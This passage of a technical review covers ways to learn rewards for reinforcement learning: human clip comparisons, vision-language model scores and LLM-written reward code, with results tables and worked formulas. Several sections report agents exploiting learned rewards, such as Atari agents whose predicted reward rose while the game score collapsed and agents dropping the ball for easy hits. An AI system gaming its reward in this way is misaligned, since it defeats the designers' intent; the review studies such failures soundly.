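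On Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons failed to clear the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. On Enduro, this method beat training on the game's score. The score-trained agent did poorly because random driving hardly ever passes a car and so earns almost no reward. Raters tended to prefer any progress towards passing, which let the agent trained on their comparisons start learning earlier. Another algorithm, DQN, gets similar results on Enduro from the game's score alone.

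The backflip had no ground-truth reward. The researchers answered 900 comparisons in under an hour, and Hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from another 800 comparisons. The evidence for both behaviours consists of videos, with no success rates and no hand-written reward to compare against. The videos show that the method can produce such behaviour, but not how reliably.

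Christiano and colleagues estimate that an Atari run costs about \$25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about \$36 in labour, assuming five hours at the US minimum wage. They conclude that cutting the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. This is true only where practice is quick and cheap. An Atari run takes 50 million steps, which would take more than 38 days on a robot that takes 15 steps a second.

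### Clip length, choice of pairs and timing

To find out which choices matter, Christiano and colleagues changed them one at a time, using scripted labels.

On the robot tasks, comparing single frames worked much worse than comparing clips and would have required far more comparisons to get the same result. The reward model learned more per answer from longer clips, but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even the shortest clips. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew in proportion to the clip's length, and the researchers chose the shortest clip for which this held.

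They had also expected some pairs to be more useful than others. They trained several reward models on different samples of the answers, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed the person the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found no benefit from this method and went back to random pairs. In Lee, Smith and Abbeel's *PEBBLE* (2021), a faster version of the method, choosing pairs the reward models were uncertain about helped a four-legged robot learn to walk but made no difference on two easier walking and running tasks. Choosing pairs at random therefore loses little on simple tasks.

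The timing of the labels mattered more. In the normal procedure for the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons come from an untrained policy and the rest arrive during training, at a decreasing rate. When all the labels came at the start, performance was poor. On Pong, the reward model sometimes learned that losing a point is bad but not that winning one is good, so the agent repeated the same rally endlessly. An untrained player loses many points and wins few, so a reward model trained only on its clips has little chance to learn the difference between a rally and a win.

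### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons can teach an agent only if some of its clips are better than others. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play hardly ever scores, so early clips all look equally bad. Each answer also carries at most one bit of information, so Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person provides only a few hundred bits per hour.

They dealt with both problems by adding recordings of an expert game tester playing nine Atari games, with three to nine episodes per game. The policy first learned to imitate these demonstrations, then trained on comparisons. In some runs, the program also paired clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's and marked the expert's as better, which added 1,000 labels to the first 500 without asking anyone. The total number of requested labels ranged from 1,133 to 6,800.

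The agents made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye without demonstrations, however many labels they received. Agents trained with demonstrations and about 1,000 comparisons beat those trained by imitation alone in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

The table compares the demonstrator's average score with the scores of two agents that used the same demonstrations and learning algorithm. One agent received 6,800 scripted comparisons plus the automatic labels, and the other received the game's score as its reward.

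| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons | Ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

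The agent trained on comparisons did better than the agent trained on the ground-truth reward in two games and worse in seven. Ibarz and colleagues note that the agent trained on the reward saw it at every step, while labels covered less than 1% of the other agent's practice. But a designer who can write a good reward would have the same advantage.

Seaquest shows a limit of the yes/no format. The player commands a submarine, shoots enemies, and has to surface for air and to deliver rescued divers. The agent never learned to surface, partly because removing episode endings made the penalty for running out of air too small. Comparisons also convey little about how much better one clip is than another. If one clip is worth 10 points, the rater gives the same answer whether the other is worth 11 or 100. The reward model can learn the difference only from other pairs that happen to fall in between.

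Human raters also introduced problems. In Pong and Breakout, they valued hitting the ball over scoring, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball and get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down deaths, which the game does not penalise, and the agent became passive. In Enduro, by contrast, the raters' own ideas about good play had helped. The raters also made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers. Assuming that 10% of answers are random allows for an error rate of only 5%, since half of random answers are right by chance. Mistakes at this rate did little harm in most games but considerably hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge.

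### Reusing a finished reward model

Agents can perform much worse when their reward model is trained once and then kept fixed to save labels. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and trained new agents on them from scratch. These agents did not do significantly better than agents trained with the normal procedure in any game, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the model wrongly scored highly.

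VICE had reported the same problem with fixed success classifiers, and the remedy here is similar. If people keep labelling, they see the exploit once it becomes common in the agent's play and mark it down. With continuing labels, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops of this kind. Good results from the original run therefore don't show that a finished reward model can train a fresh policy, and a buyer who is offered one should ask whether anyone has tried.

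### Fewer labels through old practice

PEBBLE cuts the number of labels in two ways, one of which is reusing old steps. The algorithms that Christiano and colleagues used learn only from fresh practice, partly because the rewards attached to old steps go out of date whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE stores the old steps and recalculates their rewards after each update, so soft actor-critic (the algorithm behind VICE-RAQ) can keep learning from them.

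It also lets the agent explore before anyone answers a question. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and a person can learn little from comparing two twitches. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent's reward is therefore

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t)=\log\lVert s_t-s_t^{k}\rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th closest state among those already visited. States far from anything seen before earn the most, so the first clips show a variety of movements.

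On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 scripted labels matched soft actor-critic trained on the ground-truth reward, on average over ten runs. The older method fell short of its own ground-truth baseline even with up to 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also matched training on the ground-truth reward on six simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-world, but with far more labels. It used between 2,500 and 10,000 for tasks such as closing a drawer, and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. At four seconds an answer, a person would need more than 55 hours to give 50,000 labels.

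The researchers acted as raters themselves and produced a backflip with 50 comparisons, while Christiano and colleagues used 900. The evidence is again video, and nothing shows that the two backflips were equally reliable. In a more telling test with Walker, a two-legged robot, an agent trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward reached the maximum score while walking on only one leg. Another agent walked on both after 200 human comparisons. The hand-written reward did not account for the use of both legs, which any person would notice, and the raters could teach this by comparing clips instead of writing a formula.

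### Fewer labels through earlier tasks

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, reduced the labels for a new task by training the reward model on other tasks first. They looked for starting weights $\psi$ from which a small amount of further training already gives a good reward model:

$$\min_{\psi}\sum_{i}\mathcal L\bigl(\psi-\alpha\nabla_{\psi}\mathcal L(\psi,\mathcal D_i),\,\mathcal D_i\bigr)$$

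$\mathcal D_i$ is the set of comparisons from earlier task $i$, $\mathcal L$ is the loss from before, and $\alpha$ sets the size of a training step. The expression inside the brackets gives the weights after one such step on task $i$, so the formula measures how well a starting point does after adapting. On a new task, the program returns to this starting point each time new answers arrive and adapts again using all the answers so far.

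In Meta-world, the new tasks took 200 scripted labels for closing a window or a door, 500 for unlocking a door or pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer and 2,500 for sweeping. These counts are about a twentieth of PEBBLE's. The agents matched soft actor-critic trained on the ground-truth reward on every task except pressing a button, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from so few labels.

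The pretraining used 1.5 million labels, from ten earlier tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 comparisons per variation. A program computed all the labels from hand-written rewards, so people had already done the reward engineering for ten tasks. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that recordings without rewards could also supply the comparisons, for example by preferring a policy trained for a task over policies trained for others. Robometer, the reward model from the previous section, also trains on comparisons between recorded attempts.

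Needing fewer answers made it practical to collect them from people for robot-arm tasks. In about 45 minutes, an experienced user taught a simulated arm to close a window by giving 64 answers. PEBBLE failed completely on the same task. The pretraining seems to have hindered the arm in closing a door. The arm can shut the door by slamming into it, but the pretrained reward favoured reaching for the handle first.

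These tests also show why choosing the pairs with the most disagreement can fail when people do the comparing. The two clips in such a pair often look identical because they differ only slightly in the position of the arm's joints. A program can still calculate which clip earns more reward, but a person has to guess. Hejna and Sadigh added a "skip" button and chose more pairs at random. In a separate test, four users each gave 48 answers on a simple reaching task. Results stayed good until a user's agreement with the ground-truth reward fell below about 75%.

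A test on a real Franka arm is less convincing than the simulations. The policies were trained in simulation, on 200 scripted labels for reaching and 2,000 for pushing a block, then run on the arm. The average final distance from the target was about 6 centimetres for reaching, and 19 and 6 centimetres for two block targets. These results are better than PEBBLE's, but Hejna and Sadigh counted an attempt as successful only within 2.5 centimetres of the target for reaching and 5 for pushing, so the average distances were too large to count as success on either task. Learning the reward from comparisons also did not remove the need for two cameras and printed tags to locate the block, because the policy took the block's position as input.

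Hejna and Sadigh also compared their method with the example-based control of Eysenbach and colleagues on the task of making a simulated robot run at 1.5 metres per second. Their method received 200 comparisons, and the example-based method received 200 examples of success. The example-based method did worse when its examples came from an expert runner, and it failed completely when they had the right speed but arbitrary joint positions. Nobody can supply good examples of running until some policy can already run. The comparison method also benefited from pretraining on ten other speeds, but the problem with the examples would remain without that pretraining.

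### Letting a vision-language model choose

PEBBLE still needs a person to compare the clips. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a VLM instead, so the user supplies only a sentence that describes the goal. The rest of the procedure is the same.

For each comparison, the program picks two camera images at random from the agent's practice. It first prompts the VLM to describe each image and discuss how well it meets the goal. It then gives this discussion back to the VLM and prompts it to choose the image that better meets the goal, or to answer that there is no discernible difference. The program discards pairs where the VLM sees no difference and trains the reward model on the others. Only the goal in the prompts changes from task to task. An earlier method, Motif, used a language model's preferences for the game NetHack, but that model compared text descriptions of the game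 rather than images.

Wang and colleagues tested seven simulated tasks: balancing a pole, three Meta-world tasks, folding a cloth, straightening a rope, and carrying a glass of water without spilling. The cloth and rope tasks are the most interesting, since a hand-written reward would have to track many points on a soft object. RL-VLM-F substantially outperformed four methods that also start from a sentence and camera images but compute a score directly instead of making comparisons. Three score single images, in one case by asking a VLM for a number between 0 and 1, and the fourth scores a video of the attempt. The improvement over the VLM's direct scores suggests that VLMs, like people, compare more reliably than they grade. However, outperforming these methods doesn't show how close RL-VLM-F comes to a good engineered reward.

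Christiano and colleagues found single frames far less informative than clips, so using single images is a compromise. A VLM's answers are easy enough to collect that having more of them can make up for some of the lost information. But more labels won't help when the goal is a movement, because a still of a robot upside down in the air could come from a backflip or a fall. Like the method based on success photographs, this one suits tasks whose progress is visible in a picture, but the user doesn't have to supply any photographs.

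A VLM's mistakes may also be more systematic than a tired rater's. The 10% correction assumes random errors, which tend to cancel out over many answers. If a VLM always mistakes a gripper hovering over a drawer handle for one holding it, every new answer repeats the error, and labelling throughout training no longer protects against the agent exploiting it. Before a long run, a user could label about a hundred pairs by hand, then check how often the VLM agrees and whether its errors share a pattern.

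*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) also drops the reward model and trains the policy directly on the VLM's preferences. This leaves one fewer network to train and for the policy to exploit. But without a predicted reward, researchers can't detect exploitation as Ibarz and colleagues did, by noticing that the predicted reward rose while the game score fell.

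## Scoring camera images against a sentence

RL-VLM-F starts from a sentence but still requires training a reward model on a VLM's comparisons. A more direct method feeds the sentence and each camera image into a pretrained model and uses the resulting score as the reward. Most of the early work used CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images from the internet.

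### How similarity becomes a reward

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and both vectors have the same length. Training moves the vector of a picture towards the vector of its own caption and away from the vectors of other captions. Afterwards, a picture's vector points in roughly the same direction as that of a sentence describing it. With $\mathbf g$ for the vector of the goal sentence and $\mathbf x$ for that of the camera image, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

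$$r=\frac{\mathbf g\cdot\mathbf x}{\lVert\mathbf g\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf x\rVert}$$

Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two-number vectors of length 1. If the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling" has the vector (0.6, 0.8), an image of the robot standing, at (1, 0), gets a reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. An image of it half-crouched, at (0.8, 0.6), gets 0.96, and one of it kneeling, at (0.6, 0.8), gets 1. The reward rises as the robot lowers itself, so the sentence provides a dense reward without joint-angle measurements.

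This depends on CLIP placing the three images in that order. Its training doesn't guarantee that, since captions on the internet rarely mention how far a robot has crouched.

### From collected descriptions to CLIP

Before CLIP, researchers had to collect matching words and pictures for their own robots. In *PixL2R* (2020), Goyal, Niekum and Mooney did this for 13 simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-world. They created 100 random layouts per task, trained a separate policy for each layout and recorded one video per layout. Online workers then wrote 520 descriptions, such as "turn on the faucet".

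A network was trained to score how well a video, filmed from three sides, matched a description. The target was 1 for a complete video with a matching description and −1 for a complete video with a mismatched one. If the video stopped after 40% of its length, the targets were 0.4 and −0.4, so the score for the right behaviour rose as the arm progressed. When a scene contained several objects, the mismatched description referred to one the arm was not using. Otherwise the network could have learned to check whether the named object was present, not whether the arm was using it.

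The agent received the benchmark's reward plus a shaping reward that used the network's score as its potential. Goyal and colleagues tried 39 new layouts and kept the 16 in which the benchmark's dense reward clearly beat its sparse one. Adding the shaping reward to the sparse reward significantly increased the number of successes. Adding it to the dense reward raised the average from 79 to 127 successful episodes per training run. The hand-written dense reward evidently left room for improvement, perhaps because its parameters were poorly tuned.

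However, the videos took a lot of work to produce. They came from 1,300 policies that had themselves learned from hand-written dense rewards, although human demonstrations could have replaced them. The new layouts also came from the same 13 tasks, so the test doesn't show whether the network could score a task it hadn't been trained on.

Mahmoudieh, Pathak and Darrell (2022), in *Zero-Shot Reward Specification via Grounded Natural Language*, used CLIP instead of collecting descriptions. They first used the dot product of CLIP's image and sentence vectors as the reward. On a double inverted pendulum, two linked poles that the agent must balance, agents trained with this reward did slightly better than those trained with a hand-written dense reward. They draw no strong conclusion from this because the hand-written reward was designed for agents that receive exact positions, not images.

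The plain score failed on all three robot-arm tasks: pushing one puck up to another, stacking a block, and placing a block to the right of another. When the sentence described a yellow object close to a blue one, the score rose as the objects got closer, then dropped for the image in which they were closest. CLIP could identify the objects in an image but not their arrangement.

Mahmoudieh and colleagues used CLIP only to find the objects. Grad-CAM shows which part of an image contributes most to the match with a phrase such as "red block", and the strongest point gives the block's position in pixels. Hand-written rules then turn the positions into captions. For example, one object is "on top of" another if the two are nearly aligned horizontally and the first is slightly higher. They captioned images of random arm movements this way, then trained a new CLIP-like network on the captioned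 images. The reward is 1 if the goal sentence fits the image better than the competing sentences, and 0 otherwise.

On all three tasks, agents trained on this reward did as well as agents trained on a sparse reward computed from the true positions, and as well as VICE, which was given images of the goal. Each result is an average of three runs, and the arm moved in a plane. Someone also had to write rules for nine spatial relations and pick suitable camera views for them, which is a form of reward engineering. But the rules can be reused for any objects that CLIP can find, while a hand-written reward usually fits one task.

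They also trained 18 policies on different sentences and copied their behaviour into a single policy that takes the sentence as input. Given sentences about a blue block, which had not appeared in its training, this policy kept the blocks correctly arranged for an average of 22 of 100 steps, compared with 30 on the training tasks. A policy that received no sentence averaged 15 steps with the blue block.

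### Teaching a simulated humanoid with one sentence per pose

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, returned to plain similarity with larger CLIP models. Their method, VLM-RM, works as follows:

1. The user writes a sentence, and CLIP converts it to a vector once.
2. The agent practises, and the program stores the camera images.
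3. At regular intervals, CLIP converts a batch of stored images to vectors, and their similarity to the sentence becomes the reward.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, such as soft actor-critic, improves the policy from these rewards.

CLIP never changes. In the main test, a simulated humanoid had to take up eight poses, each described in one short sentence like the one about kneeling. One of the researchers watched 100 episodes per pose and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it.

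| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Doing the splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

These are good results for such short instructions. But for each pose, Rocamonde and colleagues tested only the policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs. The table therefore shows what the method can achieve but not how often a single run achieves it. The simulator has a hand-written reward only for standing up, based on the height of the body's centre of mass, and the success rates don't include an agent trained on that reward.

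The simulated robot has round feet, so standing on one leg may be physically impossible. CLIP probably can't distinguish a robot with crossed arms or hands on its hips from one that is simply standing, because the poses look so similar. Changing the wording and the training settings did not substantially improve results on these three poses.

#### Adding a baseline sentence

An image's similarity to the goal sentence also depends on things that have nothing to do with the task. To reduce this effect, the user can add a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". If $\mathbf b$ is its vector and $L$ is the straight line through $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf g$, the reward becomes

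$$r=1-\tfrac12\left\lVert\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf x+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbf x-\mathbf g\right\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf x$ is the point on the line closest to $\mathbf x$, and all three vectors have length 1. At $\alpha=0$ the formula gives the plain cosine. At $\alpha=1$ it depends only on how far the image has moved along the line from "a humanoid robot" towards "a humanoid robot kneeling".

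A third number in the earlier example can stand for something irrelevant, such as the direction the robot is facing. The baseline is then (1, 0, 0) and the goal is (0.6, 0.8, 0). A kneeling robot that faces away from the camera might have the vector (0.36, 0.48, 0.8). Its plain similarity to the goal is 0.6, the same as that of a standing robot at (1, 0, 0). With $\alpha=1$, the kneeling robot earns 0.98 and the standing one still earns 0.6. With $\alpha=0.5$, the kneeling robot earns 0.89.

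The line might leave out something relevant, so $\alpha$ remains a setting to tune. Scores computed with most values between 0 and 1 matched people's yes/no labels of kneeling better than scores computed with 0 or 1. However, the policies in the table used no baseline sentence, and it is unclear whether one would have improved them.

#### Model size and the look of the scene

To compare rewards without training a policy each time, Rocamonde and colleagues used a measure called EPIC distance. For a yes/no goal it is

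$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the CLIP reward and the human labels. A perfect reward has distance 0, and one unrelated to the labels has distance 0.71.

The distance for kneeling fell steadily across four CLIP models of increasing size, but policies trained with the three smaller models had a success rate of 0%, and the largest model gave 100%. A reward can therefore improve a good deal before any policy learns from it. If training fails with a small model, the user can't tell whether the sentence or the model caused the failure.

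The simulator's appearance mattered almost as much. With its original colours and camera, the humanoid learned to kneel in 36% of test episodes. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera that looked slightly down on the robot raised it to 100%. CLIP was trained on ordinary internet pictures, so it probably works poorly on the flat colours of a simulator.

CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and MountainCar, where it drives a car up a hill, are benchmarks with ground-truth rewards. Agents trained only on the CLIP reward reached 100% success on both for most values of $\alpha$. However, training on MountainCar failed with the original line drawing and worked only after the researchers drew a realistic mountain and car. Both benchmarks are easy, so these results are weak evidence that the method works on harder tasks.

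### Turning similarity into a yes or no

A similarity of 0.3 doesn't show whether a task is complete, because some sentences score higher than others on almost any image. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, compare the goal sentence with a list of other goals. If $c_i$ is the image's similarity to sentence $i$, the probability assigned to goal $k$ is

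$$p_k=\frac{e^{c_k/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{c_i/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences count. When $p_k$ exceeds a threshold $\beta$, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise it receives 0.

Suppose the goal has a similarity of 0.30, two other sentences have 0.25 and 0.20, and $\tau$ is 0.05. The goal's probability is then 0.67, which counts as a success at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. Adding a fourth sentence with a similarity of 0.29 reduces the probability to 0.43, so the reward also depends on which other goals are on the list. Baumli and colleagues drew their other goals from ones they knew were achievable in the same environment.

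"Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards" trained agents in a simulated house, where they had to find, lift and move objects, and on an emulated Android phone, where they had to open a named app. It used CLIP models without adapting them, whereas MineCLIP was trained further on Minecraft videos. The agents received only the CLIP reward. As that reward rose, the ground-truth reward on goals held out of training rose too, though it stayed lower because CLIP made mistakes. The researchers saw no reward exploitation within the length of training they tried.

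Larger models also helped in Baumli and colleagues' experiments. As the model grew from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the reward classified recorded attempts more accurately, and the trained agents earned more ground-truth reward. The improvement was more gradual than the jump from 0% to 100% in the kneeling test. None of the agents trained on the ground-truth reward, so the experiments don't show how much performance was lost by using the CLIP reward instead.

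### Estimating progress from shuffled frames

Image-text similarity has done less well on recordings of real robots. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, tested LIV, a CLIP-like model with further training on videos of people. They used 20 recordings from each of the 50 robot datasets in Open X-Embodiment, a public collection. When the goal was given as a sentence, LIV's scores ordered the frames no better than chance.

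Generative Value Learning (GVL) uses a text-generating vision-language model (VLM), Gemini 1.5 Pro, to estimate the percentage of the task completed in each of 30 frames from a video. When the frames are in order, the VLM tends to return steadily rising percentages, even for videos of failed attempts. GVL therefore gives it the first frame as a reference and shuffles the frames to be scored, so that it can't infer progress from their order.

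Ma and colleagues measure the result with value-order correlation, the rank correlation between the percentages and the true order of the frames. It is 1 if the percentages put the frames in the correct order and around 0 if they are random. On one of the Open X-Embodiment datasets, GVL averaged 0.74, while prompting the VLM with one frame at a time gave −0.08. A harder set contained 250 tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress, with two recordings of each. GVL's median on this set was 0.12, which rose to 0.37 when the prompt included one scored demonstration of the task.

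On a successful recording, values that simply rose with time would also get a correlation of 1. The correlation also makes little sense for tasks like wiping or stirring, where the frames have no single correct order. To test it on attempts that included failures, Ma and colleagues classified an attempt as successful if its correlation reached 0.5. This was right for 71% of attempts on six simulated tasks, in which the policy succeeded about half the time. Asking the VLM directly whether an attempt had succeeded was right for 62%.

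They also trained policies for seven tasks on a real two-armed robot, using weighted imitation of demonstrations instead of trial and error. Steps that raised the estimated percentage counted for more. In ten trials per task, weighted imitation did better than ordinary imitation on four tasks, the same on one and worse on two. The result is modest, and there was no hand-written reward to compare it with.

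### Reading the probability of "True"

*TOPReward* addresses a weakness of GVL, which performs poorly with freely available VLMs. Writing 30 accurate percentages requires skill with numbers as well as an understanding of the video. TOPReward instead presents the video so far with a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, followed by a request to decide whether this is true. The VLM doesn't have to write an answer. The program reads the probability that the next word would be "True" and takes its logarithm:

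$$r_t=\log p(\text{True}\mid\text{video up to step }t,\ \text{instruction})$$

Repeating this for longer and longer parts of the video gives a progress curve. To scale the curve from 0 to 1, the program subtracts the lowest value in the episode and divides by the range.

The table shows the average value-order correlation on two sets of successful recordings. One contains 20 episodes from each of 33 Open X-Embodiment datasets. The other is ManiRewardBench, a benchmark built for the TOPReward tests, which contains 497 episodes of 113 real-robot tasks. The last row shows results for the trained reward model from *Robometer* (2026) for comparison.

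| Method and model | Open X-Embodiment | ManiRewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GVL, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| GVL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | not reported |
| TOPReward, Molmo2-8B | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| TOPReward, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | not reported |
| Robometer, 4B | 0.84 | 0.86 |

With the same Qwen model, reading the probability works far better than prompting for percentages, and it slightly outperforms the trained reward model. The choice of VLM makes a large difference, but larger VLMs aren't always better. The frames are in order, so a score that simply rose with time would also do well.

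A separate test changed the instruction to address this objection. Over 150 successful episodes, the average log-probability was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with one from another task, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.006. The score therefore depends on the instruction as well as the passage of time.

As with GVL, the only policies trained with TOPReward learned by weighted imitation. Each step of a demonstration had the weight

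$$w_t=\min\left(e^{0.2\,(r_t-r_{t-1})},\,2\right)$$

where $r_{t-1}$ is the previous sampled score. A rise of 2 in the score gives a weight of 1.5, and a fall of 2 gives 0.67. A real robot arm learned six tasks from 50 demonstrations each, starting from a base policy. The weighting helped on all six, for instance raising the score for putting a doll in a box from 7 to 10 out of 10. Some gains were small, such as 5.7 to 6.3 for putting a pen in a cup. Nobody tested a hand-written reward here either, and the experiment can't show whether a policy that practises by itself would exploit the score.

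### What the user still has to choose

Users still have to make several decisions even when the goal is a single sentence. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that scores from unadapted models often need normalising, a threshold or careful prompts before they can serve as rewards.

**Wording.** On the Android tasks, Baumli and colleagues got better agents from "Screenshot of [app] on Android" than from "Open [app]". CLIP learned from captions, which describe pictures and are rarely commands, so describing the finished state is safer. With TOPReward, the answer word and the format also matter. Adding chat markers to the prompt can lower the scores considerably, which may explain Gemini's poor result, since its interface requires them. An early version of TOPReward that scored the probability of the whole instruction also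 did worse, possibly because an apple in view makes the word "apple" likely whether or not the robot has peeled it. Bad wording produces similar scores for right and wrong sentences, or for finished and unfinished tasks.

GVL's weighting hurt performance on two tasks, opening a drawer and removing gears, where the overhead camera didn't show progress clearly. The value-order correlations were 0.09 and 0.19 on these tasks and at least 0.43 on the other five. A user can therefore spot a bad view before training by scoring a few successful recordings. Extra cameras may help. When Goyal and colleagues used one view instead of three, the improvement over the dense reward was no longer statistically significant.

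If the score threshold is too low, the agent is rewarded when it hasn't completed the task, and in Baumli and colleagues' set-up each false success also ends the episode. If the threshold is too high, the agent almost never receives a reward and learns nothing. A user can set the threshold using recorded attempts with known outcomes, but may have to set it again for a new sentence.

**Normalisation.** Suppose the log-probabilities in a successful attempt are −6, −4 and −1.5, and those in a failed one are −6, −5.8 and −5.5. Rescaling each episode separately gives 0, 0.44 and 1 for the success and 0, 0.4 and 1 for the failure, so the failed attempt also appears to finish the task. *Robometer* therefore left out the rescaling when comparing different attempts using TOPReward. Rescaling also requires the whole episode, so a robot that needs a reward while it is still moving has to use the raw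 score.

Recorded attempts are useful for checking all four choices, provided they include some that perform the right action on the wrong object. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that Robometer's scores separated successes from failures well overall but barely separated opening the requested drawer from opening the one above it. When they trained a policy on those scores, it opened the requested drawer more often, but it also opened the one above more often.

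## Having a language model write the reward code

People can read and correct a reward function written as code, whereas nobody can read a reward model's weights to find out why it gave a high score for opening the wrong drawer. But somebody has to write the code first. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% considered the results suboptimal. Large language models (LLMs), networks that learn from huge amounts of text and program code, can write the reward function from a typed description of the task.

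The procedure is a loop:

1. The user describes the task in a sentence or two and supplies a description of the available variables, such as object positions and joint angles.
2. The LLM returns a reward function as a program.
3. The computer runs the program. If it crashes, the error message goes back to the LLM.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on the reward, usually in a simulator.
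5. A person watches the trained policy, or a script collects statistics from the training run.
6. The comments or statistics go to the LLM, which writes a revised program, and training starts again.

The LLM does not run during practice, so the reward takes very little computation at each step, whereas a VLM has to process every image it scores. But the code can only use quantities that already exist as numbers, so on a real robot it needs the same tracking as a hand-written reward.

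### A generated reward, line by line

One of the tasks in *Eureka* uses a simulated Shadow Hand, a robot hand with five fingers, which must turn an object to a target orientation. Each time it succeeds, a new target appears. The first program from the LLM, GPT-4, was short. With shorter names and without its type declarations, it amounts to this:

```python
def reward(q, g):
    d = abs(dot(q, g) - 1) / 2
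    r = exp(-20 * d)
    temp = 20.0
    total = r
    parts = {"rotation": r}
    return total, parts
```

The two inputs in the first line are the object's current orientation `q` and its target orientation `g`. Each is a quaternion, four numbers that describe a 3D orientation.

The second line multiplies the two quaternions component by component and adds the products. The sum is 1 when they are equal and falls as the object turns away from the target. Subtracting 1, taking the absolute value and halving the result gives a difference of 0 for equal quaternions and 1 for opposite ones.

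The third line turns the difference into a reward between 0 and 1. If the object is about 52 degrees off, the sum is 0.9, the difference is 0.05 and the reward is $e^{-1}\approx 0.37$. The reward is dense because it increases as the error shrinks, reaching about 0.90 at 16 degrees off.

The fourth line has no effect. The prompt requires a named scaling factor for every reward term of this kind, and GPT-4 added one, but the line above still uses the number 20. The last three lines return the total and list its components separately, so a script can log each one during training.

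The program also contains a mistake. A quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation, but if the simulator returns the negative, the sum is −1 and a perfectly placed object earns $e^{-20}$, which is almost no reward. Even so, the policy trained on this reward averaged 9.29 targets in a row at its best.

GPT-4 then received ten readings from the training run, in which the success count rose steadily while the average reward stayed near 0.3. It kept the rotation term and subtracted a penalty that was supposed to discourage fast spinning. With $\omega$ for the object's rotation speed, the penalty is

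$$e^{-10(\omega-5)}\quad\text{if }\omega>5,\qquad 0\ \text{otherwise}$$

The penalty is almost 1 just above the limit of 5, but it falls to 0.007 at 5.5 and is practically zero at 6. The code therefore penalizes spinning slightly over the limit but hardly penalizes faster spinning, which is the opposite of the purpose GPT-4 gave in the text accompanying the code. The score still rose to 10.43, but each program at this stage had only one training run, so the improvement may be due to chance.

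Code is easier to check than a neural network, and an engineer could find both mistakes in a few minutes. But a procedure that selects programs by their scores doesn't check the code itself, and these errors did not stop the policy from learning.

### How much the model is free to write

The earliest of the three main designs leaves the LLM little room for such mistakes. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, wrote the reward terms themselves and left the LLM to choose among them and fill in the numbers. The reward has the form

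$$R(s,a)=-\sum_i w_i\,n_i\bigl(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\bigr)$$

Each $r_i$ measures how far the robot is from meeting one requirement, whose target value is $\psi_i$. The function $n_i$ turns this gap into a penalty, and $w_i$ is the penalty's weight. For body height $h$, the gap is $h-\psi$. To make a four-legged robot sit, the LLM sets a low target height and gives that term a suitable weight.

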